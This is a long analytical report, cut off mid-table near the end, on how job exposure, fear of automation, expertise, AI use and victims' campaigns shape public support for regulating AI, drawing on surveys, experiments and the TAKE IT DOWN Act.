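Economists usually score occupations by looking at their tasks. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known scores in 2024. They took the tasks that the US Labor Department lists for each occupation and asked both people and the language model GPT-4 whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. For some tasks a chatbot alone would do, while others would need extra software built around it. One of their scores is

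exposure = a + 0.5b,

where a is the share of tasks that need only a chatbot and b is the share that need extra software. In an office job with 20 tasks, of which six need only a chatbot and eight need extra software, the score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

By this test, language models alone could speed up most of the tasks in 1.8% of occupations, and with extra software the share rises to 46%. Eloundou and colleagues based their scores on the models of 2023, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

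The score measures only the time saved, so a high score can mean that AI helps a worker or that it replaces her. Suppose AI cuts the time a translation takes from eight hours to four. A translator with ten orders a month would then need 20 to stay as busy as before. If lower prices bring her only 14 orders, her paid hours fall by 30%.

The effect of AI on a worker also depends on their other tasks. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over*, the economists Freund and Mann estimate that wages rise on average in occupations heavy in processing and analysing records, because automation frees time for other tasks. But in their model, people in these occupations who specialise in the automated tasks tend to leave and earn less, so two colleagues with the same exposure score can have opposite interests.

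### How many workers are worried

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens from February and March. Among employed people, 41% were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 50% among Democrats, 41% among independents and 32% among Republicans.

People worry more about other workers than about themselves. *Substance or Spectacle?* uses Pew data from December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and reports that nearly three in four workers were concerned about workers in general but one in three about themselves. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% wanted the government to regulate AI to keep the economy stable.

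The Annenberg survey also found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the published results don't compare workers who fear for their jobs with those who don't. Party alone would produce a small gap between them, since 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation. If the three political groups were equally large and job worry made no difference within any of them, about 69% of worried workers and 66% of the rest would want more regulation. A gap much wider than 3 points would suggest that party doesn't fully explain it.

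### Slowing technology or compensating workers

The most detailed evidence linking exposure and fear to policy views predates ChatGPT. For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce in late 2018. They scored how routine each person's occupation was and how often the person did tasks that are hard to automate. They also asked roughly 1,000 respondents whether technological change would be good or bad for their own job prospects.

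The researchers then asked whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technology at work. On a scale from 0 (speed up a lot) to 1 (slow down a lot), the most pessimistic workers scored 0.28 higher than the most optimistic, with income, occupation and other characteristics held constant. Pessimists were no more supportive of higher unemployment benefits or social spending than optimists.

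Exposure predicted these policy views much less than fear did. The routine-occupation score didn't predict any of them. Workers with few hard-to-automate tasks were somewhat more supportive of slowing technology, but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fear.

The effect of fear is easy to overstate. The question had five answers, spaced 0.25 apart, so a difference of 0.28 is about one step, such as from "somewhat accelerate" to "neither". Among people the researchers had not prompted to think about change at work, 66% wanted faster adoption and fewer than 5% wanted it slower.

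Gallego and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether fear was the cause. Before the policy questions, they asked a random third of the sample about the effects of technology on their work, to bring the subject to mind without pushing people either way. They used characteristics such as age, education and ideology to predict how pessimistic everyone else was likely to be. The questions raised support for slowing technology among likely pessimists but not among likely optimists. Demand for redistribution didn't clearly change in either group.

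Other studies reach different conclusions about redistribution. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by the researchers reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports that fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills. The Spanish study's questions may have discouraged such demands by mentioning that more spending would mean higher taxes.

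A worker might also prefer to keep her job because it gives her things money can't replace. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. Most would leave if the state guaranteed them their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if it guaranteed 120%.

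However, people who thought AI more likely to automate their own job would accept less money to leave it. The amount was lower by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. This doesn't fit well with the idea that threatened workers cling to their jobs. Some may already have begun to give up on theirs, though Jacobs notes that general pessimism could explain both why they felt threatened and why they would accept less.

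### Experiments before and after ChatGPT

Telling people about automation often fails to change the policies they want. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, in which learning about workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people also kept opposing trade and immigration when she showed them that automation was a greater risk to jobs. These results don't contradict the Spanish ones, because preparing workers is different from restricting technology.

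Warnings about advanced AI haven't become reliably persuasive as the technology has grown more powerful. In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon told some Americans that human-level AI might arrive within a few years and gave others more distant dates. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given the earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed and didn't demand new policies.

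Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of their 1,041 working-age UK participants use generative AI. Using it improved these participants' opinion of the technology and didn't make them more afraid for their own jobs. Yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps out of concern for other people. The experiment took place in mid-2023, and the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* suggests that fear for one's own job may matter more as companies use AI more widely.

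An average close to zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific findings on how automation affects jobs. This information reduced worry overall but moved policy demands in opposite directions depending on people's prior beliefs.

Political messages do have some effect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A fictional politician's warning about job losses raised this by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. But support for regulation rose slightly whichever statement people read, so the warning did not clearly make people keener on restriction.

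A threat to one's own work may have a more specific effect. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The video affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. This resembles the Spanish pattern and suggests that general news about AI and jobs has less effect than seeing a machine do one's own work.

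### Why occupation makes no difference in the seven-country study

Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear difference between occupations in support for regulating AI, which may seem odd if fear for one's job matters. On their seven-point scale, managers and professionals scored 0.08 points lower than people outside the labour force, manual workers 0.09 lower and skilled non-manual workers 0.01 lower. Each difference is smaller than its margin of error of about 0.16.

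Lundgren and Tallberg think that concern about job losses is widespread rather than concentrated in particular groups. This would fit the evidence that people worry more about other workers than about themselves. An accountant and a plumber, for example, may both want rules on AI because they fear mass unemployment.

But the comparison is also poorly suited to finding an effect of exposure. It puts translators and surgeons in the same class, although AI threatens their work very differently. Like the comparison between women and men, it also holds perceived risk constant, so it would miss exposed workers who want regulation because they see more danger. In the same study's experiment, however, fear itself was associated with a stronger preference for safety.

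### What creative workers want, and what they do

The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 of its members in January 2024. In the survey, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost some work to generative AI. More than nine in ten respondents wanted companies to ask for consent before training AI on their work, and to pay for it. Support was so high that there was little room for a difference between members who had lost work and those who hadn't. Members with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply.

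Actions can be better evidence of how much people care than survey answers. About 43% of participants in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues said they would sign a petition on automation and AI, but only around 3% signed one. Of those who signed, 36% (about 1% of all participants) chose the petition purely to protect workers, and 52% chose one that combined protection with promoting the technology.

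Workers give up pay to strike, so a strike is stronger evidence of what they want than a petition. American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023, and AI was one of their main issues. The contract that ended the strike restricted how studios could use AI without banning it. Studios couldn't treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI, but writers could use it themselves if the studio agreed. The writers were also fighting over streaming pay and the size of writing teams, so we can't tell from the strike how much AI alone mattered to them.

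Actors also went on strike that year, and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. About 78% of those who voted accepted the deal, though some opponents thought its AI protections were too weak. Many illustrators and translators are freelancers who can't easily strike, so the lack of a strike is weak evidence of their views.

The Authors Guild and novelists including John Grisham sued OpenAI in 2023 for training its models on their books without permission. Winning could bring authors payment or control over training data, but it wouldn't stop a publisher from replacing a translator with a model trained on licensed books. Visual artists have also resisted by downloading Glaze, a free program that subtly alters pictures so that AI models misread their style.

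Politicians discuss restricting AI because of its effects on work. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The largest topic among work-related calls to regulate or restrict AI was protecting copyright, the creative sector and the media (36.1%), followed by protecting workers in general from displacement (27.2%).

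Creative workers don't all want the same limits. About a fifth of respondents to the Society of Authors' survey had used generative AI in their work. In September 2023, dozens of artists who used such tools published an open letter asking the US Congress to listen to them as well as to AI's critics. An illustrator who makes rough sketches with an image generator could lose time and money if strict rules on AI training made the tool worse or more expensive.

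*Labor as Capital* argues that letting workers own and sell their data can leave them worse off, because each seller ignores how the sale weakens other workers' bargaining power. Suppose an AI company offers each of 100 illustrators £500 to train its model on their pictures, and each sale improves the model enough to cost every illustrator £20 in future work. Each illustrator accepts, because her own sale earns her £500 and costs her only £20. But when all 100 sell, each gains £500 and loses £2,000. A union bargaining for all of them would refuse any offer below £2,000 each.

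## Are developers and heavy users less willing to restrict AI?

People who study or build AI are far more hopeful about it than the public, but they are nearly as likely to worry that the government will regulate it too weakly. The two groups disagree more about specific limits, such as whether to regulate a technology now or never build it. Heavy users also think better of AI than other people do, but most still want more regulation.

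An engineer, for example, might expect AI to cure diseases, fear that nobody checks her employer's models properly, and oppose a law that would end her own project.

### Experts' hopes and the limits they accept

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 US-based AI experts. Pew Research Center ran both surveys in the second half of 2024 and drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

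| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the US for the better over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more that regulation won't go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | about 60% |
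| Have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and adults differed by 39 points on AI's effect on the country but by only about 4 points on whether they feared too little regulation. Experts were more likely to be unsure about regulation (21% compared with 16% of adults). Among people with an opinion, about seven in ten in each group feared too little regulation more than too much.

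Experts and the public share many worries about AI, but experts are less concerned about job loss. That may be because they expect to gain from AI themselves, but they are also less likely to think jobs will be lost. Only 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

These experts aren't necessarily developers, because the conferences also covered ethics and social policy. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same study, 60% of university experts lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate, so company employees weren't more trusting of institutions in general. They may know more about their employers' precautions, or people who distrust companies may choose not to work for them.

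People can also worry about weak regulation without supporting a particular rule. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about specific measures, but only for hypothetical AI that could perceive the world and feel pleasure or pain. In May 2024, they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults.

| | AI researchers | Public |
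|---|---|---|
| Agree that developers should introduce safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| Agree that governments should regulate now | 41% | 66% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% | 41% |
| Disagree that governments should ban them | 66% | 41% |
| Disagree that governments should never regulate them | 78% | 70% |

Each person saw a random half of the statements, so about 290 researchers and 410 members of the public answered each one. The 25-point gap on regulating now has a margin of error of about 7 points.

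Much of the disagreement is about timing. 78% of researchers rejected never regulating but only 41% wanted to regulate now, so at least 37% rejected "never" without agreeing to "now". The researchers didn't expect such systems any later than the public did, so longer forecasts are unlikely to be the reason. They may think that rules written today would target the wrong things, or not want to lose a line of research. The second motive would fit the British poll on sexual deepfakes, where men were most reluctant to support the measure that could take something away from ordinary users.

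Researchers may be more reluctant to accept some limits on AI than others. A computer scientist who opposes a ban on machines with feelings may still support a ban on undressing apps, since that would not threaten her work.

### Women among the experts

Male and female experts are much further apart in their hopes for AI than men and women in general.

| | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
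|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the US for the better | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
| Expect to benefit personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
| Think AI's designers take women's views into account well | 50% | 27% | 33% | 22% |

Part of the difference arises because only 22% of men in one group are optimistic, so women in that group can't be 27 points less optimistic. In both groups, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to expect AI to have a good effect on the country.

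Expertise, or whatever leads people into the field, still matters more than gender. Female experts were more optimistic than men in the public. Nor does the shortage of women explain why experts as a whole are so hopeful. If w is the share of women among the experts, then

0.63(1 − w) + 0.36w ≈ 0.56,

which makes w about 0.26. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of experts would have been optimistic instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's share.

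Female experts were much more concerned than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but men and women had similar levels of concern about AI being used to impersonate people, the listed worry closest to deepfakes. This pattern doesn't fit a simple account in which women are warier because AI targets them. Female experts may also be more likely than male experts to work on AI's social effects, which would explain some of the gap.

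### Do prominent women and people of colour speak for others like them?

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the idea that adding more women or people of colour to an expert panel is an easy way to bring in the views of people at greater risk. The study compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI, who included executives, researchers, officials and artists.

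The comparison worked as follows:

1. The researchers read the magazine's interviews and picked out each person's hopes and fears.
2. The 330 participants, whom they recruited through the survey platform Prolific, wrote down their own hopes and fears, then read those of at least five people on the list.
3. Each participant saw ten random pairs of statements, drawn from 40 hopes and fears of the people on the list, and chose which of the two they would rather see money spent on.
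4. The researchers ranked the 40 statements by these votes and calculated how far down the ranking each prominent group's favourite subjects came.

The last step used a weighted average:

misalignment = Σ(mentions × rank) / Σ(mentions),

where a rank of 0 is the top of the participants' list and 1 is the bottom. Suppose that women on *Time*'s list mentioned one statement three times and another once, and that female participants ranked the first at 0.1 and the second at 0.9. The score would be (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.3. A random ranking would give about 0.5.

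The views of prominent women in AI poorly matched those of women in the public, and the same was true for people of colour. Moreira and colleagues suggest that members of these groups who rise in the AI world tend to adopt its dominant culture.

The evidence for this is weak, mainly because nobody asked the prominent people what mattered most to them. *Time*'s journalists tailored each interview to the person's achievements. A woman who campaigns for data workers in Africa would have talked about data workers, even if she was just as worried as other women about losing her job to AI. She would then score as a poor match because of what the journalist asked.

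Each statement also received few votes once the researchers split them by group. The 330 participants each compared ten pairs of statements, so every statement appeared about 165 times. About 37% of participants weren't white, so people of colour judged each statement only about 61 times. That leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on how often a statement won, enough to move many statements a long way up or down the ranking.

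Even a real mismatch wouldn't prove that prominent people fail to represent others. Participants as a whole gave low priority to removing bias from hiring software (30th of 40), including underrepresented communities (31st) and protecting data workers in poorer countries (32nd). Someone who speaks up for people at particular risk will differ from the average participant if that participant has other priorities. The people on the list also came from many countries, while all the participants lived in the United States.

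The paper by Moreira and colleagues also shows signs of carelessness. They report in their results that men were less hopeful than women, but in their discussion that men were more hopeful. They describe their hopefulness score as hope minus fear, but the printed formula subtracts hope from fear. Neither slip directly affects the misalignment score, but both are reasons to want a second study before relying on this one.

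The votes are more useful as evidence of what ordinary people want. Strict guardrails for AI came fourth of the 40 statements, and avoiding a slowdown from stringent regulation came last. Many of the prominent people also called for regulation. Moreira and colleagues suggest they did so "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but magazine interviews can't establish a motive.

### Insiders who want stronger limits

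Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who work on it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported his resignation. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

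By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his job. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who works outside these companies, published an essay urging staff who put safety first to leave them.

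Some insiders have gone beyond warning about AI and called for particular laws. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it later that month.

People who resign give up pay and often shares, so they are probably sincere. But a few resignations are weak evidence of what the thousands of colleagues who stayed believe, and staff who think the risks are small have no reason to say so publicly. Pew's survey is better evidence of how common such worries are, although it covers a much wider group than laboratory staff and included no questions about extinction.

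The insiders in the news mostly fear catastrophe, while members of the public more often mention everyday harms. The 330 participants in Moreira and colleagues' study mentioned job loss 144 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times. But they also ranked preventing AI from destroying humanity sixth of the 40 statements.

AI researchers also worry about everyday harms. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those surveyed, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, such as deepfakes, a higher share than for any other danger listed. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

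The difference matters for choosing restrictions. A rule that makes companies test their largest models for catastrophic risks wouldn't help a woman whose former classmate used a small, free app to make a fake nude from her photograph, and banning that app wouldn't make the largest models safer.

Like some victims, insiders may have seen up close how a safeguard fails. Robinson had worked on the documents meant to show outsiders whether a model is safe. Insiders like him haven't suffered the harm they warn about, but what they learned at work may have changed which rules they want.

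### Heavy users also want regulation

Researchers define heavy use differently, so their estimates of how many people are heavy users vary. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four US adults used chatbots daily. In a poll by the Washington AI Network, an industry-linked forum, 18% used AI several times a day. The Annenberg Public Policy Center counts people as heavy users if they used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and 34% of adults met that definition in summer 2026.

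In Britain, how often people use chatbots is the best available predictor of what they think of them. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, asking them to rate the models from 0 (will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). People who used the models at least weekly scored about 19 points higher than others, after controlling for age, gender, education and politics. Men scored about 7 points higher than women, and having a degree made no clear difference.

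Regular users were less likely to be worried about the risks, but most still were. Their odds of being worried were 0.35 times those of other people. Since about 70% of the whole sample were worried, this implies roughly 63% of regular users and 83% of everyone else, ignoring other differences between the groups. The survey had no question about regulation, and its volunteers were unusually familiar with the technology, with 93% having used a language model at least once.

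The best evidence on regulation comes from the United States. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the US for the better over 10 years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expect it to affect the US for the worse | 54% | 40% | 29% |
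| Expect it to harm privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Expect it to harm employment | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Say it has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a bad effect on the country, but only 8 points less likely to say that the government had done too little. With groups of this size, the 8-point difference could be due to chance. The gap between light and heavy users is probably real, because it appeared in both the spring survey (10 points) and the summer one (7 points). Heavy users who didn't want more regulation mostly thought the current amount was about right. Very few thought there was too much, and non-users were more likely to say so.

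The rows on privacy and jobs suggest why people can approve of AI and still support rules for it. People who constantly use AI expect it to harm privacy and employment just as much as everyone else does. They also feel no more secure in their jobs. Among people with jobs in the spring survey, about 42% of heavy users were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 39% of light users and 46% of non-users.

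A larger survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, had a similar result on worry. It covered 5,154 US adults in July 2026 and found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Among all respondents, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little regulation as possible to promote innovation. The sample came from an online market-research company, so it deserves less weight than Annenberg's.

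Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) seems to contradict this picture. It reports that heavy users trusted the head of an AI company more than their member of Congress on regulating AI, by 44% to 34%. The public as a whole preferred Congress, by 34% to 26%.

But equal shares of heavy users and the public chose Congress. The main difference is that 40% of the public were unsure, compared with about 22% of heavy users. The poll included only about 270 heavy users, so even their 10-point preference for company heads could be due to chance. Someone who trusts a company head to judge the rules might also want strict rules.

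Two-thirds of the heavy users in the Washington poll supported an AI data centre in their area, compared with 17% of Annenberg's heavy users. Different questions and definitions of heavy use may explain some of this gap of nearly 50 points, but its size suggests that the Washington poll reached particularly enthusiastic users.

### Does using AI change minds?

AI use and approval could be correlated because enthusiasts take up AI sooner (a selection effect) or because people come to like it when they find it useful. A third factor could also cause both. For example, a young man in a technology company may use AI because his colleagues do and like it because his firm sells it.

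Greater knowledge is a less likely explanation. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%.

An experiment can separate these explanations in a way that a one-off survey like Enock and Margetts' can't, because the researchers decide who uses AI. When Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had some of their British participants use generative AI, using it improved those participants' opinion of it. The experiment lasted a single session, though, and months of daily use may have a different effect.

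A panel survey can also help separate selection from the effect of use. If people who like AI in the spring use it more by the summer, that would suggest selection. If spring users grow fonder of AI than non-users who started with the same opinion, use is probably changing minds. The Annenberg panel is suited to both tests because 1,241 people answered in both seasons. The centre published the average change in these people's answers, but not separately for heavy users, light users and non-users.

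Even so, changes among heavy users and non-users suggest selection. Between spring and summer, heavy users fell from 38% to 34% of adults, while the share of them who expected AI to be good for the country rose from 23% to 29%. Non-users grew from 16% to 21% of adults, and the share of them who expected bad effects rose from 46% to 54%. Opinion among all adults barely moved, which fits with some of the less enthusiastic people cutting back or stopping. The shifts within each group are small enough to be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence.

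Compulsory use offers another way to test whether using AI makes people less willing to restrict it, because workers who are required to use it haven't chosen it out of enthusiasm. Nearly a third of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required AI. Researchers could compare the views of bookkeepers before and after their firms began requiring it with those of bookkeepers whose firms never introduced it.

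However, whether use causes the difference between light and heavy users may matter less for support for regulation than for approval. Even if use caused the whole difference, turning a hundred light users into heavy ones would reduce the number who want more regulation by only about seven to ten.

### When users lose something they rely on

In three decisions, AI companies took something away from their users, and those who protested described the loss as a harm in itself.

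The first involved Replika, an app that lets people create an AI companion and talk to it as a friend or partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, users in many countries found that their companions now refused erotic role-play, which had been part of a paid subscription.

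Users filled online forums with complaints, and some described grief at losing a partner. Moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version, but it didn't restore the feature for newer users. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that people who felt their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it.

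OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is less clearly a case of restriction, because the company was replacing a product and no law required it to. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. After an outcry, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

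Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that being given no choice helped turn private disappointment into a protest about users' rights. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

Character.AI, where people chat with invented or famous characters, imposed the clearest restriction of the three. In October 2025, while facing lawsuits from families and pressure from regulators, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day. The company also introduced age checks, but still let under-18s make videos and stories with the characters. Some teenagers said they were losing friends or a creative hobby, and others thought that stopping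 would do them good. Character.AI apologised to its younger users but went ahead with the change.

The companies thus gave way, at least for a time, to paying adult customers but not to children. They may have done so because of money, the greater legal risk of harm to minors, or both. The protests are poor evidence of how most users felt, since someone who had lost interest in a companion wouldn't campaign to bring it back.

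Not every protester opposes regulation. A #Keep4o campaigner who wants OpenAI to keep a model available, or to give a year's notice before removing it, is asking for a limit on the company, which would become a new duty on firms if a legislature adopted it. A Replika user might want strict privacy rules for intimate conversations but no rule against having them.

The number of people such limits could affect depends on what they cover. In Enock and Margetts' survey, 20% of adults had tried an AI companion at least once. Among people who used language models weekly, 14% used them for role-play at least occasionally and 31% for personal or emotional support. Men were more likely than women to use them for role-play, but women's odds of using them for support were about 1.5 times men's. Blocking conversations about personal problems would therefore affect women more, even though women in the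 same survey were more worried about the risks.

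## Who is heard when AI rules are written?

People harmed by AI, and their families, have pushed lawmakers and companies to act on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that endangered children. They have had less say over what the rules contain. People harmed in less visible ways, for example by an automated welfare decision, have found it much harder to be heard.

### How two schoolgirls reached Congress

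In October 2023, classmates used AI to make nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey. Within a day, pupils at Berry's school were sharing pictures of nine girls, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove Berry's picture, Ortutay reported for the Associated Press.

Berry's mother contacted Senator Ted Cruz, whose office drafted what became the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms* (Chow, 2025) describes the campaign that followed. Both girls testified at a hearing in Texas and spent hours talking to congressional offices. Cruz himself called a Snapchat executive to ask the company to remove pictures, help that few victims could hope for.

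The bill nearly failed more than once. Senator Cory Booker held it up in 2024 because he thought its language was vague and its penalties were too broad. He accepted modest changes after a backlash that included pressure from victims' families, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. That December, lawmakers put the bill into a spending deal, which collapsed when Donald Trump and Elon Musk opposed it. But in January 2025 Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and in March Melania Trump campaigned for the bill alongside Berry and Mani. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it on 19 May.

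A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that the hardest part was getting time for a vote, and that Melania Trump's support was crucial to getting it. That suggests the girls alone could not have got the law passed. But she made her case by appearing with them, so it is hard to separate her influence from theirs.

The campaign also included a father. In a statement published by Senator Klobuchar's office, Cruz credited Berry, Mani and two others, including Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator whose teenage son had killed himself after being blackmailed over intimate images. Men and boys are often victims of this kind of blackmail, but few have a parent in politics.

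### Why a victims' organisation objected

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes, or to threaten to do so. Publishing a deepfake of an adult can bring up to two years in prison, and of a child up to three. Making one and keeping it is not an offence under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) also explains the duty on platforms, which took effect a year after the criminal offences:

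1. The person depicted, or a representative, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the picture and states in good faith that it is there without consent.
2. The platform must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.
3. If it fails, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can take action against it.
4. If it removes a lawful picture in good faith, nobody can hold it liable for the mistake.

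The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image-based abuse, supported the criminal offences but opposed this removal process. Its president, Mary Anne Franks, had drafted a model federal law in 2013, and the Act used much of her wording. But she called the removal provision a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than it helped them, as Williams (2025) reports in *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”*. Her organisation warned that platforms might have to remove a journalist's photographs of a topless protest, or pornography whose performers had consented.

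The critics' argument about incentives is easy to reconstruct. Let p be the chance that a reported picture really is there without consent, F the penalty a platform can expect for leaving such a picture up, and L what it loses by deleting a lawful one. It pays to delete the picture whenever

p × F > (1 − p) × L.

If F is $50,000 and L is $50, this holds whenever p is above about 0.1%, so the platform does best to delete almost everything reported. In a letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a coalition predicted that platforms would rely on automated filters, which often remove lawful material.

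Critics also feared that a weakened FTC would fail to enforce the law, which would have the opposite effect. If the FTC penalised only one violation in a hundred, F would fall to $500, and deleting a picture would save money only when p was above about 9%. Innocent users would lose fewer pictures, but victims would have less protection. Trump had said, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," and selective enforcement could produce both problems on different platforms.

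Other victims and their advocates supported the removal process. The domestic violence network NNEDV welcomed it in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* and noted that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative had itself long called for quick removal. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had found deepfakes of herself, told Williams that young women targeted this way couldn't wait any longer. The disagreement was therefore mostly about safeguards against false reports. Representative Frank Pallone proposed an amendment to add such a safeguard, but the House committee voted it down.

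The Act's wording also leaves a gap that could matter more to someone like Berry. The criminal part deals separately with authentic images and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could therefore decide that platforms have no duty to remove deepfakes, though it also gives reasons for the opposite reading.

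Enforcement of the removal duty has barely begun. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America (2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims where to complain if a platform missed the deadline.

### Did the law reduce sexual deepfakes?

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down a week after the House vote, saying a service provider had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examined whether activity then fell on three other sites, 4chan and two it calls A and B.

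They used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event. For each section of a site devoted to deepfakes or AI images, they looked for a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had followed the same path before the vote. The estimated effect in a given week is

effect = (posts in the deepfake section) − (posts in the weighted mix).

They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, treating each in turn as the deepfake section. If the gap between the real deepfake section and its mix is larger than the gap between any other section and its own mix, chance is a less likely explanation.

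| Section | Average weekly difference in posts after the vote | Rank by size of divergence |
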